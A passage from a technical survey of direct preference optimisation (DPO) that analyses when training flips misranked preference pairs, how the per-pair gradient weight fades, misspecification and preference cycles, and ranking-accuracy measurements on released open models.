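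Both results concern a single pair, while training logs show averages. Chen and colleagues point out that Markov's inequality extends the analysis to a dataset, because the share of pairs with a loss of at least $t$ is at most the average loss divided by $t$. Suppose that β is 0.1 and no deficit exceeds 10. Every pair with a loss below 0.313 is then in the right order. If the average loss is 0.1, at most 32% of pairs can have a loss of 0.313 or more, so at least 68% are in the right order. If deficits go up to 50, an average loss of 0.1 no longer guarantees that any pair is in the right order, and the average would have to be about 0.002 to guarantee the same 68%.

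The theorem makes it possible to find the pairs with the lowest loss thresholds before training, using only β and the reference model's log-probabilities. But it does not prove that training can't reach those thresholds. Chen and colleagues describe their analysis as independent of the optimiser, and a large enough network could memorise a pair and make its loss arbitrarily low, though whether an ordinary training run reaches the threshold depends on the gradient.

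### The weight on each pair

Write $u = \beta(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}})$, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference margin is a constant, so only the policy margin contributes to the rest of the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\nabla_\theta M_\theta$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the policy margin. The sigmoid factor is the pair's weight and equals $1 - e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, so two pairs with the same loss have the same weight, whichever answer is more probable under the policy.

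At the start of training, every pair has weight $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026; Pan, Shen and colleagues, *Pre-DPO*, 2025), so misranked pairs get no extra weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weight as largest when the model currently prefers the wrong answer, which is true only if "prefers" refers to the implicit reward. A weight above 0.5 means that training has pushed the pair's margin below its starting value, which can happen even when the policy still ranks the pair correctly.

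The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *FocalPO*. They describe DPO as failing to correct pairs that the implicit reward ranked wrongly before training, but the implicit reward is zero for every answer at that point. They multiplied the DPO loss by factors that give some pairs more weight than others. Compared with plain DPO, results were worse when pairs that the implicit reward ranked wrongly got more weight, and better when correctly ranked pairs did.

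The factor meant to emphasise wrong pairs was $1 - \sigma(u)$, which is 0.5 for all pairs at the start and shrinks as soon as a pair improves. With this factor, the running pair's weight would fall from 0.42 at the start to 0.13 at the flip, compared with 0.50 to 0.27 under plain DPO. Because the variant would reduce this pair's weight faster than plain DPO does, we should not infer from it that correcting the reference model's errors harms the policy.

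The weight depends only on how far the margin has risen, so one table can show two pairs with different deficits. In the table, β is 0.1.

| Rise in policy margin | Loss | Weight | Margin if $c$ = 10 | Margin if $c$ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | −10 | −50 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 0.40 | −6 | −46 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0 (flip) | −40 |
| 25 | 0.079 | 0.076 | +15 | −25 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | +40 | 0 (flip) |

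The pair in the running example flips after a rise of 10, when it still has more than half of its initial weight. The pair with a deficit of 50 has the same weight after the same rise, but it must rise another 40 to flip, and by then it has about one seventy-fifth of its initial weight.

A simplified calculation shows how much this slows training. Suppose that a pair trains alone, in very small steps of plain gradient descent, and that a given weight always moves the margin by the same amount. The rate of change of $u$ is then proportional to $\sigma(-u)$, and solving for the time at which $u$ reaches $\beta c$ gives

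$$T \propto \beta c + e^{\beta c} - 1$$

If the weight stayed at 0.5 throughout, the time to flip the ranking would be proportional to $2\beta c$. The shrinking weight adds 3% to that time when $\beta c$ is 0.1 and 36% when it is 1. When $\beta c$ is 5, the flip takes 15 times as long as with a constant weight.

The calculation isolates the effect of the weight and does not predict how many steps a real run needs to flip a pair. In real training, the weight multiplies $\nabla_\theta M_\theta$, whose size differs between pairs, and an update for one pair also changes the margins of others. Updates on similar pairs can flip a pair that has very little weight of its own, and updates on conflicting pairs can lower a pair's margin.

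For IPO, which uses a squared loss with a fixed target, Chen and colleagues prove that if the target margin is zero or higher, a loss no greater than the square of that margin guarantees a correct ranking. With $\tau$ = 0.02, the running pair's target margin is +15, so the loss must fall from 625 to 225. The gradient is proportional to the remaining distance from the target, so it weakens linearly, with no exponential tail, as that distance shrinks from 25 to 15 on the way to the flip.

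### Premature satisfaction

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that the fading weight is a central flaw in DPO. On pairs that the reference model misranks, which they call "pessimistic", DPO weakens the gradient once the policy margin exceeds the reference margin, even if the policy still favours the rejected answer. They call this "premature satisfaction" and propose a modified loss that treats negative reference margins as zero.

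In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1, so the weight has dropped to 0.119 although the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. The arithmetic is right, but β = 1 is far above the values they train with. They chose β for DPO from 0.01 and 0.1, and used 0.01 in the run that compares DPO directly with their own loss. With the same two margins, the weight is 0.45 at β = 0.1 and 0.495 at β = 0.01, both close to its starting value of 0.5.

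| Deficit $c$ | Weight at the flip, β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.475 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.269 | 0.000045 |
| 50 | 0.378 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Once the policy margin passes the reference margin, at $u = 0$, the gradient weight at first falls almost linearly, by about a quarter of the increase in $u$. The decay becomes close to exponential only when $u$ is well above 1. Yuan and colleagues also write that the gradient shrinks exponentially as soon as the policy margin passes the reference margin, but they base this on an upper bound for the weight, $e^{-u}$, which is twice the true weight at $u = 0$. Premature satisfaction is therefore a serious obstacle for pairs with a large $\beta c$ and a minor one for pairs where $\beta c$ is below about 1.

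For a loss without a reference model, Yuan and colleagues give the weight as $\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$, which depends only on the policy's own margin. At β = 0.1, the weight on the running pair would start at 0.73 and fall to 0.50 at the flip, while the weight on the pair with a deficit of 50 would start at 0.993. Such a loss would give misranked pairs extra weight, but it also gives up the comparison that ties the policy to the reference model.

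Whether the loss becomes small too soon depends on what the policy should do. If the data contain labels from many raters, those favouring $y_l$ push the margin back down, and the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is where this balances the upward push from the other labels. For the pair with a deficit of 50 and 90% agreement, the optimal margin is about −28. Flipping the ranking would overshoot this optimum, because at β = 0.1 a flip is justified only if agreement exceeds 99.3%. In general, the weight at the flip is $1 - \sigma(\beta c)$, so when this weight is tiny, the ranking is reversed at the optimum only if raters agree almost unanimously.

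This defence of DPO is weaker when each pair has a single label, because the optimum then requires the ranking to flip and fading slows the policy's progress towards it.

Still, the fading of the weight is useful. Pan and colleagues cite a warning by Rafailov and colleagues that a constant weight can make the model degenerate. A label may also be wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger push may amplify the error if the reference model was right to disagree with it.

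### The undesirable solution space

Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about what they call the undesirable solution space, the region between a negative reference margin and zero. They state in Proposition 3.4 that if $M_{\text{ref}} < -\Delta r/\beta$, this region is not empty, and that the gradient inside it weakens as the margin approaches zero, which makes the region hard to leave.

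The region exists under much weaker assumptions than they make. Whenever the reference margin is negative, there is a gap between it and zero, whatever the raters prefer. The weakening also occurs, since the weight is below 0.5 throughout the region and falls as the margin rises.

The proof then concludes that the policy remains trapped, which is too strong because it relies on the weight approaching zero near the boundary. The weight at the boundary is actually $\sigma(-\beta c)$, which is 0.27 for the running pair. The label's push is always upwards and never vanishes, so under the simplified calculation above every pair leaves the region in finite time, although a pair with a large $\beta c$ may need far more steps than any real run takes.

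The gradient's weight depends on how far a pair's margin is from its reference margin, not from zero, so nothing special happens to the gradient at a margin of zero. If the shrinking weight alone slowed training, pairs that started at different distances below zero would slow at different margins. Yang and colleagues describe many pairs as getting stuck just below zero, but a cluster there would need another explanation.

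Yang and colleagues also state that the gradient is small when the reference margin is sufficiently negative. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) similarly claims that a reference model that misranks a pair shifts the sigmoid towards saturation and shrinks the gradient. Neither claim holds at the start of ordinary DPO training, when the policy and reference model are identical, as Yang and colleagues note in their appendix. Their equal negative margins cancel, so the gradient weight is 0.5.

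Both statements implicitly hold the policy margin fixed while the reference margin varies. With a policy margin of zero, a reference margin of −50, and β = 0.1, the weight is indeed 0.0067, but that is the weight when the ranking flips, after training has raised the policy margin from −50 to zero.

Pairs can start training with unequal weights if the policy and the reference are different models, as in Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO. It trains a model once, uses the result as the reference, and then trains again from the original model. If the first run raised the running example's margin from −10 to −6, its weight at the start of the second run is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 0.60. If the first run lowered the margin to −14, the weight is 0.40. Pan and colleagues want this unequal weighting because it favours pairs that the model was able to learn in the first run. The starting weight still depends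 on how the first run changed the margin, not on whether the ranking is right.

Yang and colleagues offer a geometric picture as well. As β grows without limit, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

$$\max(0,\; M_{\text{ref}} - M_\theta)$$

This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the policy margin passes the reference margin. If the reference ranks the pair wrongly, its margin is negative, so the loss can reach zero while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. In this limit, any improvement over the reference removes the gradient. At β = 0.1 the curve is far from a hinge. After the policy margin rises by 4, the running pair still has 74% of its initial loss and 80% of its initial gradient weight.

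### Why a flip may not happen

A pair can stay misranked because the optimum does not require a flip, because the gradient has shrunk, or because training stopped too soon. Here is one example of each at β = 0.1.

| Reason | Example | Loss on a label for $y_w$ | Weight | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The optimum keeps the ranking | $c$ = 10, 70% agreement, margin −1.53 | 0.357 | 0.30 | None, if the data contain the true rater shares |
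| The gradient has faded | $c$ = 50, one label, margin −10 | 0.018 | 0.018 | A flip, but very slowly |
| Training stopped early | $c$ = 10, one label, margin −6 | 0.513 | 0.40 | Probably a flip fairly soon |

The loss on an individual pair helps to tell fading from early stopping. A misranked pair whose loss is still around 0.5 has kept most of its weight, so fading can't be the main reason it has not flipped. Fading is a plausible explanation only when the loss is already low and the pair is still misranked. The average loss can't be used to tell the two apart, because it mixes both kinds of pairs with pairs that were ranked correctly from the start.

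Chen and colleagues found that training had corrected fewer than 10% of misranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Theorem 4.1 is consistent with this result but does not explain it, because the theorem gives the loss that each pair would have needed, and a pair can fail to reach that loss for any of the three reasons.

Some pairs stay misranked for more than one reason. With a deficit of 50 and 90% agreement among raters, the ideal policy would leave the pair misranked. If the dataset contains only one of those raters' votes, the DPO optimum flips the pair, but the gradient fades long before training gets that far. This may leave the model close to what the raters' true preferences justify, but the fading has nothing to do with those preferences.

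Lowering β helps with two of the three causes. For a deficit of 50, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the agreement needed for a flip from 99.3% to 62.2% and raises the weight at the flip from 0.0067 to 0.38. The distance stays the same, since the margin must still rise by 50. In plain gradient descent, a lower β also makes every step smaller, because β multiplies the whole gradient. By the simplified calculation, the running pair would take about 7.5 times as many steps to flip at β = 0.01 as at 0.1. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which Yuan and colleagues use, largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient, so they should remove most of this slowdown.

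## Theory: preferences the implicit reward cannot represent

The formula for the optimal shift assumes that the policy can take any margin on any pair and that a single reward explains the raters' choices. If either assumption fails, the implicit reward itself can rank pairs wrongly, even with unlimited accurate labels and the lowest possible training loss. An error in the difference between two implicit rewards moves the policy margin by 1/β times as much, so at β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 moves the margin by 5.

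### Policies that cannot fit every pair

Because a language model's answers all share the same parameters, it may be unable to express the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what happens when the true reward lies outside $\mathcal{R}$, the set of implicit rewards that the model can produce. DPO then settles on

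$$\arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, $p_r$ is the probability that the reward $r$ predicts, and $n$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two answers. If the model can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts have no effect. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the pairs with the most comparisons carry the most weight.

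Their example has no prompt and three answers, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Raters therefore tend to prefer the second answer to the first and the first to the third. The policy has a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta \propto [\,e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\,]$$

The reference model has θ = 0 and assigns the same probability to all three answers. A positive θ ranks only the pair of first and third answers correctly, and a negative θ ranks only the other two pairs correctly, so no value of θ ranks all three pairs correctly.

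| Comparisons of 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3 | θ after DPO | Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO makes the best answer the least likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value. The figures are for β = 1. Another β would only divide θ by that β, so the wrong order and the fall in reward occur at any β.

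Neither accuracy measure would reveal the problem. The implicit reward ranks the pair that makes up 50 of the 60 comparisons the way most raters do, which gives it an accuracy of 83%. Because the reference model is uniform, the policy ranks the answers in the same order and also scores 83%.

RLHF with the true reward would choose a negative θ regardless of the counts, because any positive θ lowers the average reward and incurs a KL penalty. That advantage depends on a good reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) proves that RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class cannot express the optimal policy. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

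Experiments on both cases used GPT-2 Large and an online form of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. RLHF did better when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, and DPO did better when only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trained.

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be more limited than the reward model in practice. A reward model only has to score complete answers. To match the optimal policy, a language model must also adjust each token's probability according to the rewards of all the answers the reference model might go on to write.

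### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, AuxDPO, which gives each training answer an adjustable offset $\delta$ and adds it to the implicit reward in the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Unrestricted offsets could fit the labels by themselves and leave the policy untrained. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, if used as the reward in RLHF, would not move the policy away from the reference model to first order. Formally, the average of $\delta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over prompts and the reference model's answers must be zero.

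In the three-answer example, a small change in θ moves probability between the first two answers and barely affects the third. An equal offset for the first two answers therefore satisfies the constraint, and the true rewards can be split as

$$[1, 2, 0] = [-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0] + [1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0]$$

The policy can represent the first part with βθ = −0.5, and the offsets supply the rest. Every comparison now fits exactly, so the counts no longer affect the solution. AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an average reward of 1.20 with both sets of counts.

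The guarantee that AuxDPO matches RLHF holds only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. At β = 1, the exact RLHF optimum for this example is θ ≈ −1.0, with an average reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only half as far. At β = 10, the two solutions differ by about 5%, but DPO usually uses β = 0.1 by default.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on part of the benchmark used for testing. The two benchmarks were RewardBench 2, which supplies preferred and rejected answers, and MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions they turned into pairs of a right and a wrong option. AuxDPO had higher ranking accuracy than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data.

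Training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 32.4%, while training with DPO raised it by 14.3%. For Qwen3 0.6B, AuxDPO raised accuracy by 18.4% and DPO lowered it by 8.2%.

The model's generated answers also improved. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

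It is less clear whether AuxDPO helps for the reason the theory gives. Its advantage was especially large when Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last block or a small adapter, which supports that explanation because these settings leave the policy least flexible. But the advantage remained when they trained all the parameters, a setting in which the theory has a problem.

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, while UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, or 680,000 answers. If the gradients of those answers' log-probabilities are linearly independent, small parameter changes can produce any combination of implicit rewards on them. Then only zero offsets satisfy the constraint, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO.

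The version for large models avoids this by replacing the constraint with a penalty on each batch and keeping the offsets away from zero. Those offsets may help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels. A run with the same offsets but no penalty would help separate the explanations.

A large model can probably fit the training pairs, so its limits may matter little for them. Those limits matter more for answers outside the dataset, whose rankings depend on how the shared parameters generalise.

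### Preferences that no score can express

Extra parameters don't help if no reward can reproduce the raters' preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses it to show that as few as three raters can produce group preferences that no reward model can capture.

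*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities. Each majority has log-odds of $\log 2$, so the log-odds around the triangle sum to $3 \log 2$, or about 2.08. Differences between scores sum to zero around a triangle, because each score is added once and subtracted once, so no scores can match these log-odds. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, DPO's optimum gives all the answers the same implicit reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

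Wills and colleagues turn this sum into a measure of how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Their triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$, is the average squared sum of log-odds around a random triangle of answers to the same prompt. It is zero exactly when some score explains all the preferences. They use it to bound the excess loss, which is the gap between DPO's loss and that of a predictor free to choose a separate probability for every pair:

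$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I} \;\le\; \text{lowest achievable excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{A}{8} + \frac{\mathcal{I}}{24}$$

Here $A$ measures how closely the model can approximate the best possible score differences. A larger network can bring $A$ close to zero, but $\mathcal{I}$ depends only on the preferences and on which answers were sampled for the dataset. The lower bound also requires all true and predicted preference probabilities to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ (this $\delta$ is unrelated to the offsets in AuxDPO).

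For the cycle above, $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.96 when answers are drawn uniformly with repeats allowed. With a flexible model, the lowest excess loss is 0.038, which lies between the bounds of 0.018 and 0.040.

These results assume that both answers in a pair come independently from the same distribution, which isn't true of datasets that pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The theory also excludes unanimous preferences because their log-odds are infinite. The guarantee that a larger network shrinks $A$ applies to simple feed-forward networks with sufficiently smooth scores, but not to transformers trained by gradient descent.

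The bounds also don't show how large the problem is in practice. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites evidence of intransitive comparisons in games, animal behaviour and human judgments, but Wills and colleagues leave methods for estimating triangle-curl to future work. Estimating it would require at least three answers per prompt and several ratings of each pair. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no triangles, so cycles can't stop a flexible model from fitting it. Cycles could still cause conflicts between similar prompts that the model treats alike.

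Dong and colleagues study how finely a model distinguishes between answers. A coarse representation loses information by merging different answers. A finer one exposes more preference cycles. They found this pattern for reward models and DPO, using synthetic data and ratings of jokes and sushi. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

A richer representation that keeps every distinction the coarser one made can express all the same rewards, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Any rise in the measured loss must come from how well the rewards were fitted.

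Data can also satisfy the Bradley-Terry model even when the fitted score is a poor measure of quality. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a score fits exactly whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions. If a strong model writes every preferred answer and a weak model writes every rejected one, the fitted score is the log of the strong model's probability of an answer divided by the weak model's. This score measures which model was more likely to have written the answer, and it reflects quality only as far as the two models' answers differ in quality.

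### What a low loss guarantees

Wills and colleagues also bound implicit reward accuracy in terms of the DPO loss. If the excess loss is $\varepsilon$, this accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best that any predictor could achieve. For an excess loss of 0.01, the gap is at most about 14 percentage points. The inequality follows from standard results on logistic loss and holds for any network, whether or not the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

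Ranking accuracy cannot be guaranteed in the same way. At 70% agreement, the policy that minimizes the loss still misranks the pair in the running example. On a dataset of such pairs, DPO could therefore reach the lowest possible loss and the highest possible implicit reward accuracy with a ranking accuracy of 0%.

### Mixed raters and the choice of comparisons

Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. This can happen when each rater follows the model but different groups have different rewards. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups:

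| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Overall, 50.2% of raters prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 52.0% prefer answer 2 to answer 3, and 57.5% prefer answer 1 to answer 3. These majorities form a consistent order of 2, 1, 3, but the log-odds of preferring 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2 sum to 0.23 instead of zero.

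Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward then ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to an alternative drawn from the dataset's distribution. The result assumes unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to reach the optimum. Raters prefer answer 1 to answer 3 more often than they prefer answer 2 to answer 3, so answer 1 gains on answer 2 as answer 3 becomes more common in the dataset. If answers 1 and 2 are equally common, DPO ranks answer 2 first when answer 3 makes up 2% of sampled answers and answer 1 first when it makes up 4%.

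Such a small change is enough only because the raters are almost evenly split between answers 1 and 2. No rater has changed their mind, though, and more data drawn in the same proportions would not correct the ranking. The counts matter here because no single reward fits the raters, not because the policy is too limited to express a perfectly consistent reward, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example.

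To test how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents and calculated Borda counts without training a model. For 306 questions (20%), some change from uniform sampling altered the ranking of the options, and for 136 it altered the top choice. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. Survey options differ from chatbot answers, so the 20% figure may not carry over to preference datasets.

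Shirali and colleagues want the policy to maximise the average reward across groups, but they prove that the ranking by average reward can't be recovered from anonymous comparisons, which don't record how strong each group's preferences are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far alignment methods can fall short of the best average benefit to users, and finds that RLHF's shortfall has no upper limit if the comparison pairs are not independent draws from one distribution.

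Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on chatbot answers, with labels from three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. The ranking by DPO's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs. Using only labels on which all three groups agreed raised the agreement to 71.7%, and raised that of an explicit reward model from 89.6% to 93.9%. Mixed preferences seem to account for only a few points of DPO's error in this experiment, and they don't explain why DPO did so much worse than a reward model trained on the same kind of labels.

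## Measurements on released models

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured how often open language models give the preferred answer in a pair the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Answer length accounts for much of this, so the low scores are weaker evidence against DPO than they first appear.

### Fourteen models on six datasets

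The survey's full results list 14 models. The oldest is GPT-2, from 2019, and the larger ones, such as Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, have about 7 billion parameters. Four had been through preference training: Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset and ranked the answers twice, once by summed log-probability and once by the length-normalised average. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 14 models.

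| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Summed | Length-normalised | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | Crowdworkers | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% | 50% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation | Four raters per pair | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% | 50% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | Reddit votes | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% | 50% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training | Reddit votes | 35.1–35.9% | 56.3–60.3% | 50% |
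| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Synthetic | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback, exact order | GPT-4 | 1.2–1.8% | 2.1–3.5% | 4.2% |
| StackExchange, exact order | Votes and accepted answers | 12.7–22.6% | 28.3–33.2% | Depends on the number of answers |

The last two rows use a much stricter test. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, and a model gets credit only if it puts all four in the right order. There are 24 possible orders, so chance is about 4%. A model that swaps two neighbouring answers has five of the six pairs right and still scores zero for that prompt. These percentages therefore can't be compared with the 50% baseline. All 14 models score below chance.

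Synthetic Instruct is the exception to the low scores. Most models rank over 90% of its pairs correctly by average log-probability, and GPT-2 ranks 81.5% correctly. GPT-2 had no preference training, so the preferred answers must differ from the rejected ones in some way that next-word prediction picks up, such as fluency. Gemma-7B-IT ranks only 56.6% correctly, 36 points below the pretrained Gemma model. Their accuracies by summed log-probability are nearly equal, so a scoring problem seems a more likely cause of the gap than preference training.

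Each of the four preference-tuned models has an earlier version in the survey:

| Before → after | HH-RLHF test, summed | HH-RLHF test, normalised | AlpacaFarm, summed | AlpacaFarm, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr SFT → DPO | 46.2 → 46.5 | 49.5 → 50.9 | 41.5 → 42.1 | 54.5 → 54.3 |
| Tulu 2 → Tulu 2 DPO | 46.7 → 46.1 | 51.8 → 51.4 | 41.9 → 42.1 | 53.2 → 53.4 |
| Llama 2 → Llama 2 Chat | 46.3 → 46.2 | 52.1 → 52.0 | 42.1 → 40.2 | 53.0 → 53.4 |
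| Gemma → Gemma IT | 46.5 → 46.7 | 51.9 → 52.5 | 40.4 → 39.1 | 53.6 → 55.6 |

No score changes by more than 2 points, and several go down. For Llama 2 and Gemma, the earlier version is the pretrained model, so the comparison covers supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

However, these models may never have trained on HH-RLHF or AlpacaFarm. Chen and colleagues note that many have no documented training data. A small change on unfamiliar pairs could mean that DPO fails to correct rankings, or that it corrects them only on its training data.

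Zephyr on UltraFeedback is a better test, because the standard Zephyr recipe uses that dataset for DPO. Its normalised exact-order score rose from 2.7% to 3.5%. The gain is small for familiar data, but the recipe trains on only one pair per prompt, while the score requires all four answers to be in the correct order.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't help much either. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred answers alone, ranking accuracy did not increase significantly. They did not find this surprising, since such training gives the model no information about how preferred answers compare with rejected ones.

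### Length decides most of the summed rankings

The 14 models' summed scores on HH-RLHF are unusually close, with 1.2 points between the best and worst. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points. If the models ranked the pairs independently with the same underlying accuracy, the gap would typically be about 5 points. The models must therefore agree on nearly every pair, even though GPT-2 is far weaker than Mistral 7B, so something common to all of them must determine the rankings.

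Length is the obvious possible explanation. Suppose the preferred answer has 150 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and a model gives both an average log-probability of −1.5 per token. The total log-probabilities are −225 and −150, a margin of −75. To rank this pair correctly, the model would have to give the preferred answer an average above −1.0. Few pairs of sensible answers to the same question differ that much in how predictable their tokens are.

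If length decided every ranking, a summed accuracy of 46% on HH-RLHF would mean that the preferred answer was longer in about 54% of pairs. The figure would be about 60% for AlpacaFarm and 76% for the Stanford test set. Anyone with the datasets could check these percentages by counting tokens.

The summed score can be very misleading on the Stanford data. A rule that always picked the *less* probable answer would be right about 76% of the time on the test set, far above the normalised score of any model. This is probably because Reddit users vote for longer comments, which have lower probabilities, and not because the models have learned the users' preferences backwards.

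Accuracy on the same dataset also depends on which pairs are sampled. Every model scores 11 to 12 points higher on the training split than on the test split by summed log-probability, and 12 to 17 points higher by average log-probability. Prior exposure to the training data cannot explain the whole gap, because GPT-2 is older than the dataset and its accuracy by average log-probability still rises from 40.6% on the test split to 56.9% on the training split. The two samples must differ in some other way, perhaps in length or subject.

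Length normalisation raises ranking accuracy by about 5 points on HH-RLHF, 12 on AlpacaFarm and 20 on the Stanford data. Length therefore explains why accuracy falls below 50% with summed scores. But even after normalisation, the models rank little better than chance on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, with accuracies of 50% to 56%.

One unusual word can change the per-token average of a very short answer a lot. Averages can also favour long answers, because later tokens are often easier to predict when the model has more text to go on. A normalised score near 50% is better evidence of weak ranking than a summed score of 40%, but it is still an imperfect measure of preference.

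### Extreme pairs

Chen and colleagues list several HH-RLHF training pairs with the reference margin from a Pythia 2.8B model and the loss after DPO. They averaged the loss over three training runs, using the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each. In the most extreme pair, a user asking about VPN services says they will check one on a review site. The preferred answer gives about 150 words of further advice, while the rejected answer is "You're welcome."

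The reference model's deficit on this pair is 457.6, which makes the short reply about $10^{199}$ times as likely as the long one. The table compares this deficit with those of other pairs from the paper. The third column applies the loss threshold for a flip at β = 0.1.

| Topic of the pair | Deficit | Loss needed for a flip | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN services | 457.6 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.05 |
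| Bath toys | 423.4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.2 |
| Brainwashing | 418.7 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.95 |
| Skills of a receptionist | 0.45 | 0.671 | 0.16 |
| Holidays in Austria | 0.28 | 0.679 | 0.19 |
| Putting a piano out of tune | 0.26 | 0.680 | 0.86 |

Chen and colleagues searched over values of β from 0.01 to 10 for this model, so the thresholds illustrate the scale and may not be the ones that applied in training. At β = 0.01, the ranking of the VPN pair would reverse at a loss of 0.010, which is low but plausible. At β = 0.1, no realistic training run would reach the required loss, and reversing the ranking would be optimal under the KL-penalised objective only if fewer than about one rater in $10^{20}$ preferred the short reply.

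This ranking is probably not a mistake. "You're welcome." is one of very few short, polite replies, but there are countless ways to write 150 words of advice about VPNs. A model could write long, helpful advice 95% of the time and "You're welcome." the other 5%, and any particular piece of advice would still be far less likely than the short reply. That model would fail the ranking test on this pair even though it usually does what the rater wanted.

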